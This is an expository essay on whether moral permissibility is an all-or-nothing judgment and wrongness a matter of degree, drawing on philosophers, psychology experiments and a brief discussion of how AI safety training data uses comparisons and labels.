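# Permissibility as an all-or-nothing judgment and wrongness as a matter of degree

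## Judging that an act is forbidden and judging how bad it is

People judge some acts to be allowed and others forbidden. They also judge some acts to be worse than others, even among acts they consider forbidden. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how these two kinds of judgment are related. "Forbidden" may name a separate category, the far end of a scale of badness, or the answer to a question only loosely connected to how bad an act is. The disagreement also matters in practice, because developers train AI assistants on human judgments of both kinds.

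Four cases show the difference. In the first, a plane passenger refuses to switch seats with one of two newlyweds whom the airline has seated apart on the way to their honeymoon. *Within your rights* (Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, 2024) adapts this case from the philosopher Julia Driver. The other three are breaking a promise to have lunch, stealing a car, and murder, all from the opening lines of *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (Hurka, 2019).

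If someone asks whether each act is allowed, a natural reply is that the passenger may keep the seat and that the other three acts are forbidden unless there is some unusual excuse. But the three forbidden acts are not equally bad. Murder is much worse than stealing a car, which is worse than breaking the promise to meet for lunch. The passenger's refusal is perhaps a little mean, although it is allowed. The broken lunch promise is forbidden, as murder is, but it seems much closer in badness to the refusal to give up the seat.

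A permissibility judgment is a judgment that an act is allowed or forbidden. A wrongness judgment is a judgment that an act was morally wrong, whether given as a yes-or-no answer or on a scale. Seriousness is how wrong a wrong act is compared with other wrong acts, as when Hurka calls murder "more seriously wrong" than car theft.

### Four classes of moral judgment

Psychologists studying acts like these ask different questions: how bad the act is, whether it is morally wrong, whether it is permissible, or how much blame the person deserves. Most call the answer a "moral judgment", whichever question they asked. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of this research, Malle (2021) sorts the answers into four classes.

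An evaluation is a judgment that something is good or bad, and it can be about anything. People can judge a car theft to be bad, or a hailstorm that dents the car. A norm judgment is a judgment that an act is permitted, required or forbidden. People use norm judgments to guide what others do, so these judgments are usually about intentional acts that nobody has performed yet. For example, someone might say "you can't take that car" to a person who is about to take it.

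For Malle, wrongness judgments are about what someone has already done. To call an act morally wrong is to judge that a person intentionally broke a moral norm, and the person's reasons matter. In one of Malle's examples, it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he hurts her while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Blame applies more widely, since people also blame each other for accidents. If a man forgets his handbrake and his car rolls into the neighbour's fence, the neighbour may blame him on the ground that he could and should have prevented it.

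| Class of judgment | Typical words | Typical object | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good, bad | anything | 300–600 milliseconds |
| Norm judgment | permissible, required, forbidden | an intentional act not yet performed | unknown |
| Wrongness judgment | morally wrong, immoral | an intentional act already performed | 800 milliseconds |
| Blame judgment | blame, reproach | a person's intentional act, or unintentional behaviour and its outcome | 1,600 milliseconds |

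The figures in the last column come from very different measurements, so they do not show that the mind registers badness first and only later works out what is allowed. The 300 to 600 milliseconds for evaluations is the time to the earliest electrical responses in the brain. A conscious judgment that something is bad takes about 1,600 milliseconds, as long as a judgment of blame. The figure for wrongness comes from a task in which people had to classify single words naming wrong or neutral acts within a time limit. There is no estimate for norm judgments. Malle suggests that the more complex judgments may build on the simpler ones, but also points out that anyone who reacts to an act as a violation has already applied a norm to it, at least implicitly. So a permissibility judgment could come before the judgment of badness as easily as after it.

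### Deontic and evaluative concepts

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between deontic and evaluative concepts. Peterson explains in *Ethics in the Gray Area* that we use deontic concepts to tell people what to do and evaluative concepts to assess what things are worth. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, classes required, permitted, forbidden and optional as deontic, and good, bad, neutral, better, worse and best as evaluative.

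Berker gives five reasons for treating the families as distinct. The first is that we can define the deontic terms through one another. An act is required if not doing it is not permitted, and forbidden if not doing it is required. We can't define "bad" using "good" and negation in this way, since it may be good to do something without being bad to leave it undone.

"Forbidden" also differs from "bad" in that it just means "not permitted", whereas "bad" means more than "not good". Something can be neither good nor bad, but Berker finds no such neutral zone between required and forbidden. Acts that are permitted but not required don't seem to form one. If either of two antidotes would save a patient's life, giving the first is permitted but not required, and it would be very odd to call it halfway to being forbidden.

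"Good" comes in degrees. It has a comparative and a superlative, and it combines with "very" and "somewhat". Berker holds that no act is ever "more required" than another, or "somewhat forbidden". Other philosophers dispute this claim, and much of the argument about permissibility depends on whether it is true.

The last difference Berker gives is that whether an act is permitted depends on what else the person could have done. Giving a patient a drug that half works may be required when no other drug is available, but forbidden when a full cure is also available, even though the drug does the same amount of good in both cases.

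The word "wrong" appears on neither of Berker's lists, and it is hard to place. Philosophers commonly treat "wrong" and "impermissible" as equivalent, and Peterson adopts that convention for simplicity. Malle instead describes a wrongness judgment as a merger of an evaluation and a norm judgment. If the philosophers' convention matches ordinary thought, then "wrong but permitted" is a contradiction. Murray and colleagues think it is not, and they rely on cases like the passenger who keeps the seat. Philosophers call such an act suberogatory, meaning bad to do but not forbidden.

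### Categories, rank orders and graded scales

To ask whether permissibility is a category or a point on a scale, we need to know what categories and scales are. The standard account comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales by the operations that produce them in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Temperature illustrates most of his classification.

Someone without a thermometer can sort the days of last summer into hot days and the rest, but this doesn't show how days in the same category differ. The same person can also rank the days from coolest to hottest. This rank order doesn't show how far apart the days are, so the hottest day may have been a fraction of a degree or ten degrees hotter than the next hottest. A thermometer adds the distances. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also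 equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. A graded scale is an ordering in which the distances also have meaning.

The distances between wrong acts matter for moral judgment because people seem to make claims about them. Sinhababu (2018) observes in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way* that a hot summer day and a cold winter night are closer to each other in temperature than either is to the centre of the sun, and thinks that the gaps between wrong acts can be just as uneven. A rank order of the lunch promise, the car theft and the murder could not, on its own, express how uneven the gaps between them are.

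Even a graded scale may lack a natural zero. The zero point of a scale is its origin, and on the Celsius scale people fixed it by convention. For this reason an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. In Fahrenheit the same two readings are 140 and 86, and the "twice" has vanished. On the Kelvin scale, where zero is a true absence of heat, the hotter object turns out to be only about a tenth hotter. Stevens expressed the freedom to choose an origin with a formula. One can replace every reading *x* on such a scale with

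*x′* = *ax* + *b*

where *a* is positive, and lose nothing. The number *a* changes the size of the unit and *b* moves the origin. Subtract one reading from another and *b* cancels, so no collection of differences, however large, reveals where zero is.

A cut-off is the point on a graded scale at which a verdict changes, such as the temperature at which "not hot" becomes "hot". The scale itself does not determine where that point is. Thirty degrees may be hot for a day in Norway but mild for one in the Sahara. Sinhababu makes the same point about height: a seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan. In moral judgment, the cut-off would be the degree of badness beyond which an act counts as forbidden. The zero of a scale need not be a cut-off, but people can place it at one that interests them. The Celsius scale has its zero at the freezing point of water, so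 a minus sign indicates a risk of ice.

Numbers alone do not make a graded scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no immediate reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 6 to 7. The same doubt applies to ratings of wrongness. Sometimes it is unclear whether the numbers are even in order. Berker criticises a well-known experiment in which the psychologists Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser had people rate acts from 1 to 7, with 1 labelled "forbidden", 4 "permissible" and 7 "obligatory". The obvious reading of a 3 on this scale is "a little bit forbidden", which makes sense only on the disputed assumption that forbiddenness comes in degrees.

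### Four views of how the judgments are related

There are four main answers to the question of how permissibility is related to badness and wrongness.

- **A pure category.** An act is either permitted or forbidden, and neither status comes in degrees.
- **A pure matter of degree.** Acts are better or worse, or more or less wrong, and no sharp line divides the allowed ones from the forbidden ones.
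- **A cut-off on a scale.** Acts lie on a graded scale of badness, and an act is forbidden when it lies beyond a certain point.
- **Two separate judgments.** Permissibility and wrongness are answers to different questions and rest on different grounds, so an act can be wrong and still be permitted.

The example of the passenger on the plane separates these views fairly well. If permissibility is a pure category, keeping the seat is permitted, even if it is rude. If everything is a matter of degree, the refusal is slightly bad or slightly wrong, and there is no further question of whether it is permitted. On the cut-off view, the refusal is bad but not bad enough to be forbidden, and a sufficiently worse refusal would be. Someone who thinks there are two separate judgments can say that the passenger acted wrongly and was entirely within their rights.

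Murder and car theft are less useful for this purpose, because all four views can allow that murder is worse. Peterson explicitly accepts that murder can be more wrong than speeding on what he calls the binary theory. On that theory, every act that has a moral status of this kind is either right or wrong, and no act is somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Peterson's own view, gradualism, is that such acts exist.

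Gradualism is only one way of making permissibility a matter of degree. Alastair Norcross, the best-known defender of scalar consequentialism, holds that acts are better or worse depending on their consequences and that no further fact makes them right or wrong. Sinhababu accepts this scale but wants to keep the words "right" and "wrong". On this account, an act can be right in the way that a day can be hot, which brings Sinhababu close to the cut-off view.

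Some of these claims are about morality and others are about the mind. Norcross could be right that there is no fact about which acts are forbidden, even if people sort acts into forbidden and allowed as readily as they sort days into hot and cold. Experiments give direct evidence about how people sort acts. Drawing conclusions about morality from them requires a further argument, such as that a moral theory ought to fit the judgments people make on reflection.

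### Comparisons and labels in the training of AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants collect moral judgments in two main ways. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the worse one or the less harmful one. For an absolute label, the rater judges one response on its own, for example as safe or unsafe. Asking whether it is worse to steal the car or to break the lunch promise calls for a comparison, while asking whether stealing the car is allowed calls for a label.

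Developers train assistants on both kinds of judgment. *BeaverTails* (2023) collects human judgments in which raters labelled responses safe or unsafe and also ranked them by how harmless they were. The training method in *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses both kinds of judgment about harm, and raters judge helpfulness separately. When two responses are both labelled unsafe, the labels don't show which is worse. A rater who compares two harmless responses must still pick one as the less safe, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out, so comparisons don't show where the cut-off between safe and unsafe lies.

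Absolute labels can express degrees. In the evaluation for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's reviewers scored the safety of each response from 0 to 3, with "borderline unsafe" and "borderline safe" as the middle values. Raters for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) also judged the harmfulness of requests on a four-point scale. The researchers then collapsed the four points into two to train a program that detects harmful requests, so they, not the raters, decided where to divide the scale.

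## The view that permissibility is all or nothing

On this view, an act is either permitted or forbidden, with no degrees of either, just as a person is either married or not. The passenger on the plane either may keep the seat or may not. Murder is no more forbidden than breaking a promise to meet for lunch, though it may be far worse.

### Permission in logic and in action

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It builds on the fact, which Berker also uses, that these terms define one another. If *P*(*A*) stands for "*A* is permitted" and *F*(*A*) for "*A* is forbidden", then

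*P*(*A*) ↔ not *F*(*A*)

where the arrow means that each side is true exactly when the other is. To give such formulas a meaning, logicians usually imagine all the ways events could go and mark some of them as acceptable. An act is permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable course of events, and forbidden if it happens in none. There is no degree of "at least one". If the passenger keeps the seat in some acceptable course of events, keeping it is permitted, and it makes no difference how many others there are.

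Malle points to a well-known finding in survey research that ordinary speakers don't treat "forbidden" and "not permitted" as equivalent. They are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. A defender of the view can reply that "forbid" merely sounds harsher, but would then be conceding that ordinary usage doesn't follow the logic exactly.

A better argument starts from the premise that rules exist to guide action. Someone who asks "may I take the car?" will either take it or leave it, so the answer "it is 70 per cent permitted" would be useless. However much weighing goes on beforehand, people can follow a rule only if it ends in a yes or a no.

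Some acts come in amounts, as when a driver breaks the speed limit by a little or a lot. But each speed is a separate option, and the driver still needs to know which speeds are allowed. The limit may be precise even if the choice of number was arbitrary.

However, the argument shows only that the choice is all or nothing, not that the standard used to make it is. A shopper either buys a coat or doesn't, but can choose by comparing coats for warmth and price without first dividing them into permitted and forbidden. In the same way, someone could pick the least bad act available.

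Defenders of the all-or-nothing view can appeal to what happens after an act. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2012) describe a norm as a rule that specifies which acts are required, permissible or forbidden, independently of any law or institution. When people learn of a violation, they typically respond with anger, condemnation and blame, and sometimes with punishment. To respond this way, a group needs to know whether a violation has occurred, and it can't learn that just from knowing which option was least bad. Groups draw the line between permissible and forbidden acts in very different places. Among the Semai of Malaysia even insults are impermissible, while the Yanomamö of South America permit violence to settle conflicts.

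### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar who also works in cognitive science, has developed the best-known psychological version of the view. Mikhail proposes that people have a moral grammar that works rather like the grammar of their language. English speakers can tell that a string of words is not a sentence even if they can't state the rule it breaks. In a diagram from a presentation by Mikhail (2023), a linguistic grammar sorts its input into "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", and a moral grammar sorts its input into "permissible" and "impermissible", with no output in between in either case.

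On this account, the mind first works out who caused what, the person's aim, and which effects were means to that aim or side effects. It then applies rules to this description of the event. One candidate rule is the principle of double effect, which sometimes allows a person to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not to use the harm as a means to that good.

The main evidence comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the bystander case, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to throw a large man off a bridge into its path. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke 1998) began this line of research, and Mikhail's presentation shows the results of an early experiment from it with 40 people. Their answers to the two cases differed so much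 that chance would produce such a difference less than one time in a thousand.

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, then put such cases to thousands of people on the web. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, reports that 85% thought it permissible to divert the trolley and 12% thought it permissible to throw the man. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference, and people must be responding to something about the act.

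It is less clear that they are responding to double effect. Hauser and colleagues also used a pair of cases in which the bystander diverts the trolley towards a large man on a side track. In one, the track loops back towards the five, and only the man's body prevents the trolley from reaching them. In the other, a heavy object behind the man would have stopped it anyway. The man's death is a means in the first case and a side effect in the second, so the principle predicts a split like the one between the bystander and the footbridge. But 56% approved of diverting the trolley in the first case and 72% in the second, a much smaller gap. May also notes that Joshua Greene and colleagues used closely matched versions and found no significant difference.

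Each person answered yes or no, so the 56% counts people and does not measure how permissible the act is. The same caution applies to *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), in which participants judged whether it was OK to cut in line in various situations. A plain rule against cutting would have produced low approval everywhere, and a rule with one fixed exception would have split the situations into an approved group and a disapproved group. Approval instead varied by degrees across situations. This is good evidence against a single simple rule that everyone shares, but much weaker evidence against all-or-nothing verdicts, since people may draw sharp lines in different places.

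The comparison with language doesn't settle the question either. Speakers often find a sentence slightly odd rather than plainly wrong, and linguists disagree about whether the grammar itself produces these intermediate reactions. Mikhail's theory has only two outputs, and the trolley experiments offered only two answers. The experimental results can show which features of an act make people more likely to answer "impermissible", but they can't rule out that something graded lies behind the answer.

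### Breaking a rule and acting wrongly

Rules can matter to moral judgment without belonging to an innate grammar. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) tested a simpler account, in which people know certain rules and notice when an act breaks one. The rival account came from psychologists who explained the footbridge case by emotion, arguing that the thought of throwing a man to his death is upsetting in a way that the thought of pulling a switch is not.

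Two of their three experiments therefore removed most of the emotion by replacing the people with teacups that a mother had forbidden her child to break. In one story, a child diverts a toy train so that it breaks one cup instead of five. In the other, a child throws a cup at a toy truck to stop the truck from breaking five others. Hardly anyone is horrified by a broken teacup, yet participants' answers showed the same kind of asymmetry as in the trolley problems, so emotion can't be the whole explanation.

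In the third experiment, participants judged separately whether an action violated a moral rule and whether it was wrong all things considered, since "is it wrong?" can mean either. They distinguished between the two, and could judge that an act broke a rule but was not wrong overall, for instance when enough was at stake. Nichols and Mallon propose that the overall judgment depends on rules, emotional responses, and assessments of good and bad consequences.

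The experiments support an all-or-nothing ingredient in moral judgment more clearly than they support all-or-nothing permissibility. Whether an act breaks a rule may well be a yes-or-no matter, but someone on the footbridge who asks "may I push him?" wants the overall verdict, which also depends on how great the harms and benefits are.

Later work fits the idea that rules are one of several factors in moral judgment. In *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations*, people's acceptance of rule violations in general accounted for about 18% of the variation in how they judged harmful acts in dilemmas. The strength of this link differed between "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, such as the switch.

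Some people do not treat even the question of whether someone broke a rule as purely factual. Turri, in *Excuse Validation*, found that about half of people say that someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and blamelessly has not broken it. These people consider whether the person has an excuse, not just whether the act violates the words of the rule.

In the talk *Rational learners and moral rules*, Nichols (2015) suggested that children infer such rules from limited evidence using the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. Suppose a child is unsure whether a rule covers only four kinds of conduct or those four and four others. The child sees three violations, each of one of the first four kinds. If each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the probability of this is 1 under the narrow rule and (4/8)³, or one in eight, under the broad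 one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by eight to one, even though it is consistent with both.

A defender of all-or-nothing permissibility can explain graded judgments as uncertainty. Each candidate rule classifies an act as either permitted or forbidden, but the learner can be more or less confident in the rule. Someone who hesitates over an act, or rates it near the middle of a scale, may be unsure whether it is forbidden rather than sure that it is somewhat forbidden.

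### Moral judgments in half a second

If people store acts as wrong or not wrong, they should be able to sort them quickly. Malle based his estimate of 800 milliseconds for wrongness judgments on a time-limited word task that Cameron, Payne and colleagues devised in *Implicit moral evaluations* (2016). Participants saw two words in quick succession. They had to ignore the first and press one key if the second named a morally wrong act and another key if it did not. The wrong acts included murder, theft and lying, and the neutral words included baking, golf and whistling.

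In the first experiment, 65 undergraduates had 400, 500 or 800 milliseconds to answer. According to Malle, almost 80% of people could make the judgment in under 500 milliseconds on average. But when the first word was neutral, people with a limit of 500 milliseconds missed 29% of the wrong acts and called 32% of the neutral ones wrong. With 800 milliseconds, these errors fell to 12% and 10%, although the average answer took only 555 milliseconds.

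Blind guessing would produce errors about half the time, so Cameron and colleagues used a model to separate judgment from guessing. In it, *I* is the probability that a person succeeds in judging the word as instructed, and *B* is the probability of answering "wrong" when nothing else determines the answer. After a neutral first word, the probability of calling a neutral act wrong is

(1 − *I*) × *B*

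With the 500-millisecond limit, the estimates were 0.38 for *I* and 0.53 for *B*, which gives 33%, close to the 32% observed. With 800 milliseconds, *I* doubled to 0.76. So with the shorter limit, people made the requested judgment on well under half of the trials.

Fast sorting shows that people have ready access to the moral status of familiar kinds of act, but it is little evidence of the form in which they store it. Anyone can quickly sort a day of 40 degrees and a day of minus 10 into "hot" and "not hot", although temperature is graded, and murder and baking are about as far apart as those two days. Cameron and colleagues describe their first words as coming from two ends of a continuum, from typically wrong to typically not wrong, and they chose a yes-or-no answer because they needed one for their model. A test for an underlying scale would have to include acts such as the passenger's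 refusal, which are much closer to any line between wrong and not wrong.

Another difficulty is the meaning of the words. Sripada and Stich point out that "murder" roughly means killing someone impermissibly, and "theft" means taking something impermissibly. A participant who knows English can therefore correctly answer that murder and theft are impermissible without consulting a moral rule.

A second experiment, with 100 undergraduates and a 500-millisecond limit, is harder to reconcile with the idea that people answer quickly by recognizing a moral category. It added words for bad things that are nobody's wrongdoing, such as cancer, rabies and bankruptcy. After a neutral first word, people called 73% of the wrong acts morally wrong, 52% of the merely bad things, and 33% of the neutral ones. Cameron and colleagues suggest that participants had trouble keeping their negative feelings separate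 from the moral question. People seem to be able to notice within half a second that something is bad, but often can't tell in that time whether it is wrong.

Speed also doesn't show whether people are applying a rule consciously. In *Dual processes and moral rules*, Mallon and Nichols argue that psychologists have too readily assumed that conscious reasoning takes a lot of mental effort. "That's stealing, and stealing is wrong" is reasoning, but it takes little effort. Some evidence also suggests that quick judgments follow the letter of a rule less closely than slow ones. In experiments described by Decision Science News, a rule's moral purpose affected how people interpreted it when conditions favoured spontaneous judgment, and they kept closer to its text when conditions favoured analysis.

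### Forbidden acts and impossible ones

Perhaps the line looks sharp because forbidden acts don't normally occur to people as options. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* tested a similar idea with 240 actions in 12 stories. In one story, Emily is about to serve a cake she baked for her son's class when she realises that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead (ordinary), lie that the cake is nut-free (immoral), discover a nut-free cake in the house (improbable), postpone the party for a month (irrational) or zap the nuts out of the cake (impossible).

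Each of the 584 participants answered one of five yes-or-no questions about every action, such as whether it would be morally acceptable, whether it would be okay to do, or whether Emily should do it. Some had 1,550 milliseconds to respond, and the researchers asked the others to reflect first. Another 192 people judged whether the same actions were possible.

Under time pressure, the five moral questions became nearly interchangeable. For each question, the researchers calculated the share of people who said yes to each action, then correlated these shares between questions. The average correlation was 0.97 for fast answers and 0.89 for slow ones. For the immoral actions alone, it was 0.83 for fast answers and only 0.23 for slow ones. People apparently distinguish between what is acceptable and what someone should do mostly when they take their time.

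Hurried participants also became more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions were not permissible, while their answers about immoral actions hardly changed. Across the five questions, the correlations between moral judgments and fast judgments of possibility ranged from 0.68 to 0.80 when the moral judgments were fast and from 0.53 to 0.71 when they were slow. Random key-pressing would have weakened these correlations, and a general tendency to say no under pressure would not have strengthened them.

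The result suggests that people start with a rough set of options they take seriously and treat everything else as ruled out. This fits the all-or-nothing view, because an action is either in the set or not. But finding a nut-free cake in the house is not a moral offence. If hurried people say that it isn't okay, their quick category is broader than "forbidden", and they abandon much of it when they have time to think. The set may even have a graded basis, since an action might drop out once it is improbable enough or bad enough.

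### Why some forbidden acts are worse than others

The obvious objection to the view is that some forbidden acts are far more serious than others, as the broken lunch promise, the car theft and the murder show. If one act cannot be more forbidden than another, it is unclear what the murder has more of than the other two.

Defenders answer that the murder is worse, or more blameworthy, and that neither is a degree of impermissibility. Similarly, a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty, and the sentence can then range from a fine to life in prison. Malle's classification is consistent with this answer. Badness is continuous and blame is graded. Blame, for instance, rises steadily from someone who merely thinks about violating a norm, to someone who wants to, to someone who intends to. Norm judgments appear to be mostly categorical, which fits the rarity of phrases like "more permissible"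 in English.

Judgments of badness can also change while the verdict stays the same. Malle describes an experiment by Linke in which people judged the theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they found the theft, but not how morally wrong they found it. Sripada and Stich note that some societies prohibit both marriage within one's own tribal unit and sex within the nuclear family as incest, but people seldom consider the marriage as severe.

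The answer works well when the graver act does more damage, but less well when the damage is the same. May describes two cases: James poisons an innocent person to save five others, while Robert saves five by withholding an antidote from someone who then dies. People consistently judge harmful actions like James's to be worse than harmful omissions like Robert's, although the difference is sometimes small. One person dies in each case, so the outcome can't explain the difference. Blame doesn't easily explain it either, since Fiery Cushman found that whether someone acts intentionally affects judgments of wrongness more than it affects blame.

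A defender can still say that James's act is worse as an act, apart from whether it is forbidden. But the features that make acts worse, such as doing harm rather than allowing it, are largely the same ones that distinguish forbidden acts from permitted ones under moral rules. If the same features determine both, a single scale with a threshold between permitted and forbidden acts begins to seem the simpler explanation.

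Experiments that ask people to rate acts have not resolved this. Malle cites work by O'Hara and colleagues in which people gave violations very similar ratings whether they were asked how wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy the violations were. Ratings of "forbidden" seemed to reflect the gravity of a violation as much as the other ratings did. Malle objects that a rating scale may push people into grading a judgment that they normally treat as categorical. May also worries that fine-grained scales can pick up small differences that have little to do with the difference between right and wrong. Both concerns are reasonable, but a task with only two answers would make a graded judgment look categorical.

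## The view that wrongness is a matter of degree

The claim that wrongness comes in degrees can mean three things. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Thomas Hurka keeps the distinction between right and wrong acts but adds that some wrong acts are more seriously wrong than others. Norcross, in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006), drops that distinction from fundamental moral theory and keeps only better and worse. Peterson thinks that a single act can be partly right and partly wrong.

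### Degrees of seriousness among wrong acts

Some Stoics held that all moral wrongs are equal, since large and small moral mistakes are both failures to act correctly. Hurka thinks that all wrongs are equally wrong but that some are more serious than others. On this view, wrongness is like being over six feet tall, which does not come in degrees even though height does. Seriousness is like how far over six feet a person is, which is a lot for someone of six feet ten and only a little for someone of six feet one.

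Wrongness can vary in degree, as height does, only if something that makes acts wrong also varies in degree. Hurka finds this in W. D. Ross's theory, on which people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, each of which holds other things being equal. When two duties conflict, an act is wrong if it violates the stronger one. Since duties differ in strength, wrong acts can differ in seriousness.

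There are at least two ways to measure how serious a wrong is. One is to consider only the strength of the duty the person violated, which Hurka calls absolute strength. Another is to use the gap between that strength and the strength of any duty the person fulfilled by the same act. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. The first act is more serious by absolute strength (10 versus 6), but the second is more serious by the gap (5 versus 4).

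The gap seems the better measure when someone does too little good. A person who ought to save ten people from drowning might save only six, so as not to miss the start of a television show. Measured by absolute strength, this is as bad as saving nobody, whereas measured by the gap it is as bad as letting four people drown when able to save them.

Killing seems different. In one case, a doctor kills a homeless person and uses the organs to save five patients. If only the gap counted, the five rescues would make this killing much less serious than an ordinary murder, but Hurka doubts that the doctor should feel much less guilt, or that a court would reduce the sentence more than slightly. Absolute strength alone also gives a strange result, because it makes killing one person to save nineteen as serious as killing one to save nobody. Hurka therefore proposes combining the two measures for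 wrongs like killing.

Suppose that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty lives. The duty not to kill is then as strong as the duty to save twenty. If the killing saves *n* lives, where *n* is less than 20, and both measures have equal weight, its seriousness is

½ × 20 + ½ × (20 − *n*) = 20 − *n*/2

The unit here is the seriousness of failing to save one person whom one ought to have saved.

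| Lives saved by killing one person | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 19 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 20 | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |

By the gap measure, the seriousness of the wrong shrinks steadily as the killing saves more lives, and is close to zero just before the killing becomes permissible. On the mixed view, it falls by half a unit with each life saved, then drops from 10.5 to zero at the twentieth. So a theory can have degrees of seriousness and still have a jump between wrong and permissible. Derek Parfit described a killing that saves one life too few as only "slightly wrong", which fits the gap measure. Hurka finds the jump more plausible, but concedes that others may not share this intuition and that using the gap measure for every kind of wrong is defensible.

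More serious wrongs call for more intense or longer-lasting guilt, more blame and, if wrongdoers deserve punishment at all, harsher punishment. Someone unsure which of two acts is more serious can therefore ask which calls for more guilt. The test is imperfect, because guilt, blame and punishment also depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. A person who kills out of sadistic hatred deserves more blame than one who kills in excessive anger at an injustice, and shame about a bad motive is hard to distinguish from guilt about the act. On Hurka's account, a murderer deserves more blame than a thief partly because murder is a more serious wrong, so blame can't replace seriousness. This complicates the defence of all-or-nothing permissibility that treats murder as more blameworthy than theft but no more wrong.

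Degrees of seriousness also help with decisions under uncertainty. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor can choose among three treatments. One of the first two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third is safe and will cure the condition almost entirely. If the right act is the one that is actually best, the third treatment is certain to be wrong, while each of the others has an even chance of being right. A doctor who wanted only to avoid acting wrongly would have to gamble with the patient's life. Peter Graham suggests minimising expected seriousness instead. If choosing the safe treatment has a seriousness of 1 and killing the patient has a seriousness of 100, the expected seriousness is 1 for the safe treatment and 50 for each of the others.

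Some moral theories can't account for degrees of wrongness. Kant tests an act by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction, and the principle either passes or fails. Hurka points out that, on this reading, the theory makes a lying promise to have lunch as serious as murder. Sinhababu raises a similar problem for theories that condemn an act just because it is a theft. Stealing a child's most beloved stuffed animal is worse than stealing one the child hardly cares about, but both are equally thefts. A defender of all-or-nothing rules can explain the difference only by appealing to something that varies, such as how much the victim loses.

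### Better and worse without right and wrong

Utilitarians judge acts by how much wellbeing they produce. Traditionally, they have said that an act is right if no available alternative would produce more, and wrong otherwise. "Satisficing" utilitarians require only that an act do enough good. Norcross argues that a utilitarian has no reason to care about either threshold.

The argument compares two donors, Smith and Jones, who each earn $500,000 a year. Suppose morality requires each to give 10% of their income to charity. Smith is wavering between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. The extra 1% is $5,000 in either case, and it does the same good whoever gives it. A utilitarian who can persuade only one of them therefore has no reason to choose Smith over Jones, even though only Smith would move from acting wrongly to acting rightly.

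If crossing the line matters only a little, equal sums could hide this, so Norcross makes them unequal. The requirement is now $10,000 each. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. Persuading Smith raises $1,000 and turns a wrong act into a right one, while persuading Jones raises $1,001 but Jones still acts wrongly. If the difference between right and wrong were worth more than a dollar, it would be more important to persuade Smith, which Norcross thinks no utilitarian would accept.

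Norcross also thinks any choice of line is arbitrary. People attach great importance to the difference between first and second place in a race, but they also give medals to the top three, and they could have honoured those three equally. Requiring 10% rather than 9% seems to him a similar convention.

The argument doesn't depend on the line being arbitrary, because a scale can have a meaningful zero without anything special happening when one crosses it. Norcross thinks there is a natural zero between good and bad states of the world, which depends on whether the experiences in them are, on balance, better or worse than no experience. In one example, two gods are each about to toss a coin to decide which world to create. Bart will create a world worth either +1 or −1, and Lisa one worth either +1 or +1 billion. Someone with time to talk to only one of them should talk to Lisa, even though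 only Bart's coin decides between a good world and a bad one.

Gerald Lang objected that the argument from persuasion proves too much. McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, sets out the objection by changing the numbers slightly, so that the persuader can move either Smith from 9% to 10% or Jones from 10% to 11%. If Smith moves, both men's gifts are equally good. If Jones moves, his gift is better than Smith's. A utilitarian persuader doesn't care which happens, so by Norcross's reasoning it shouldn't matter whether one act is better than another. But facts about which acts are better than others are the only kind of moral fact that Norcross wants to keep. Sinhababu, who is otherwise sympathetic to Norcross, accepts Lang's point and doesn't use the argument.

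A further difficulty is that Smith may have a reason to care about acting rightly even if nobody else does. Norcross answers in *Morality by Degrees* (2020) with the case of a utilitarian who wakes up with a hangover and remembers facing two decisions the day before. In the first, the better of the two options under consideration was the best available, and it would have produced 10 more units of happiness than the other. In the second, the better of the two would have produced 11 more, but a third, still better option was available. The utilitarian remembers choosing the better of the two options in only one of the decisions, but not which one. Norcross thinks a utilitarian should hope it was the second, even though that would mean having acted wrongly both times. The case is persuasive about what to hope for, but someone who asks "did I do wrong?" may not be asking which outcome to hope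 for.

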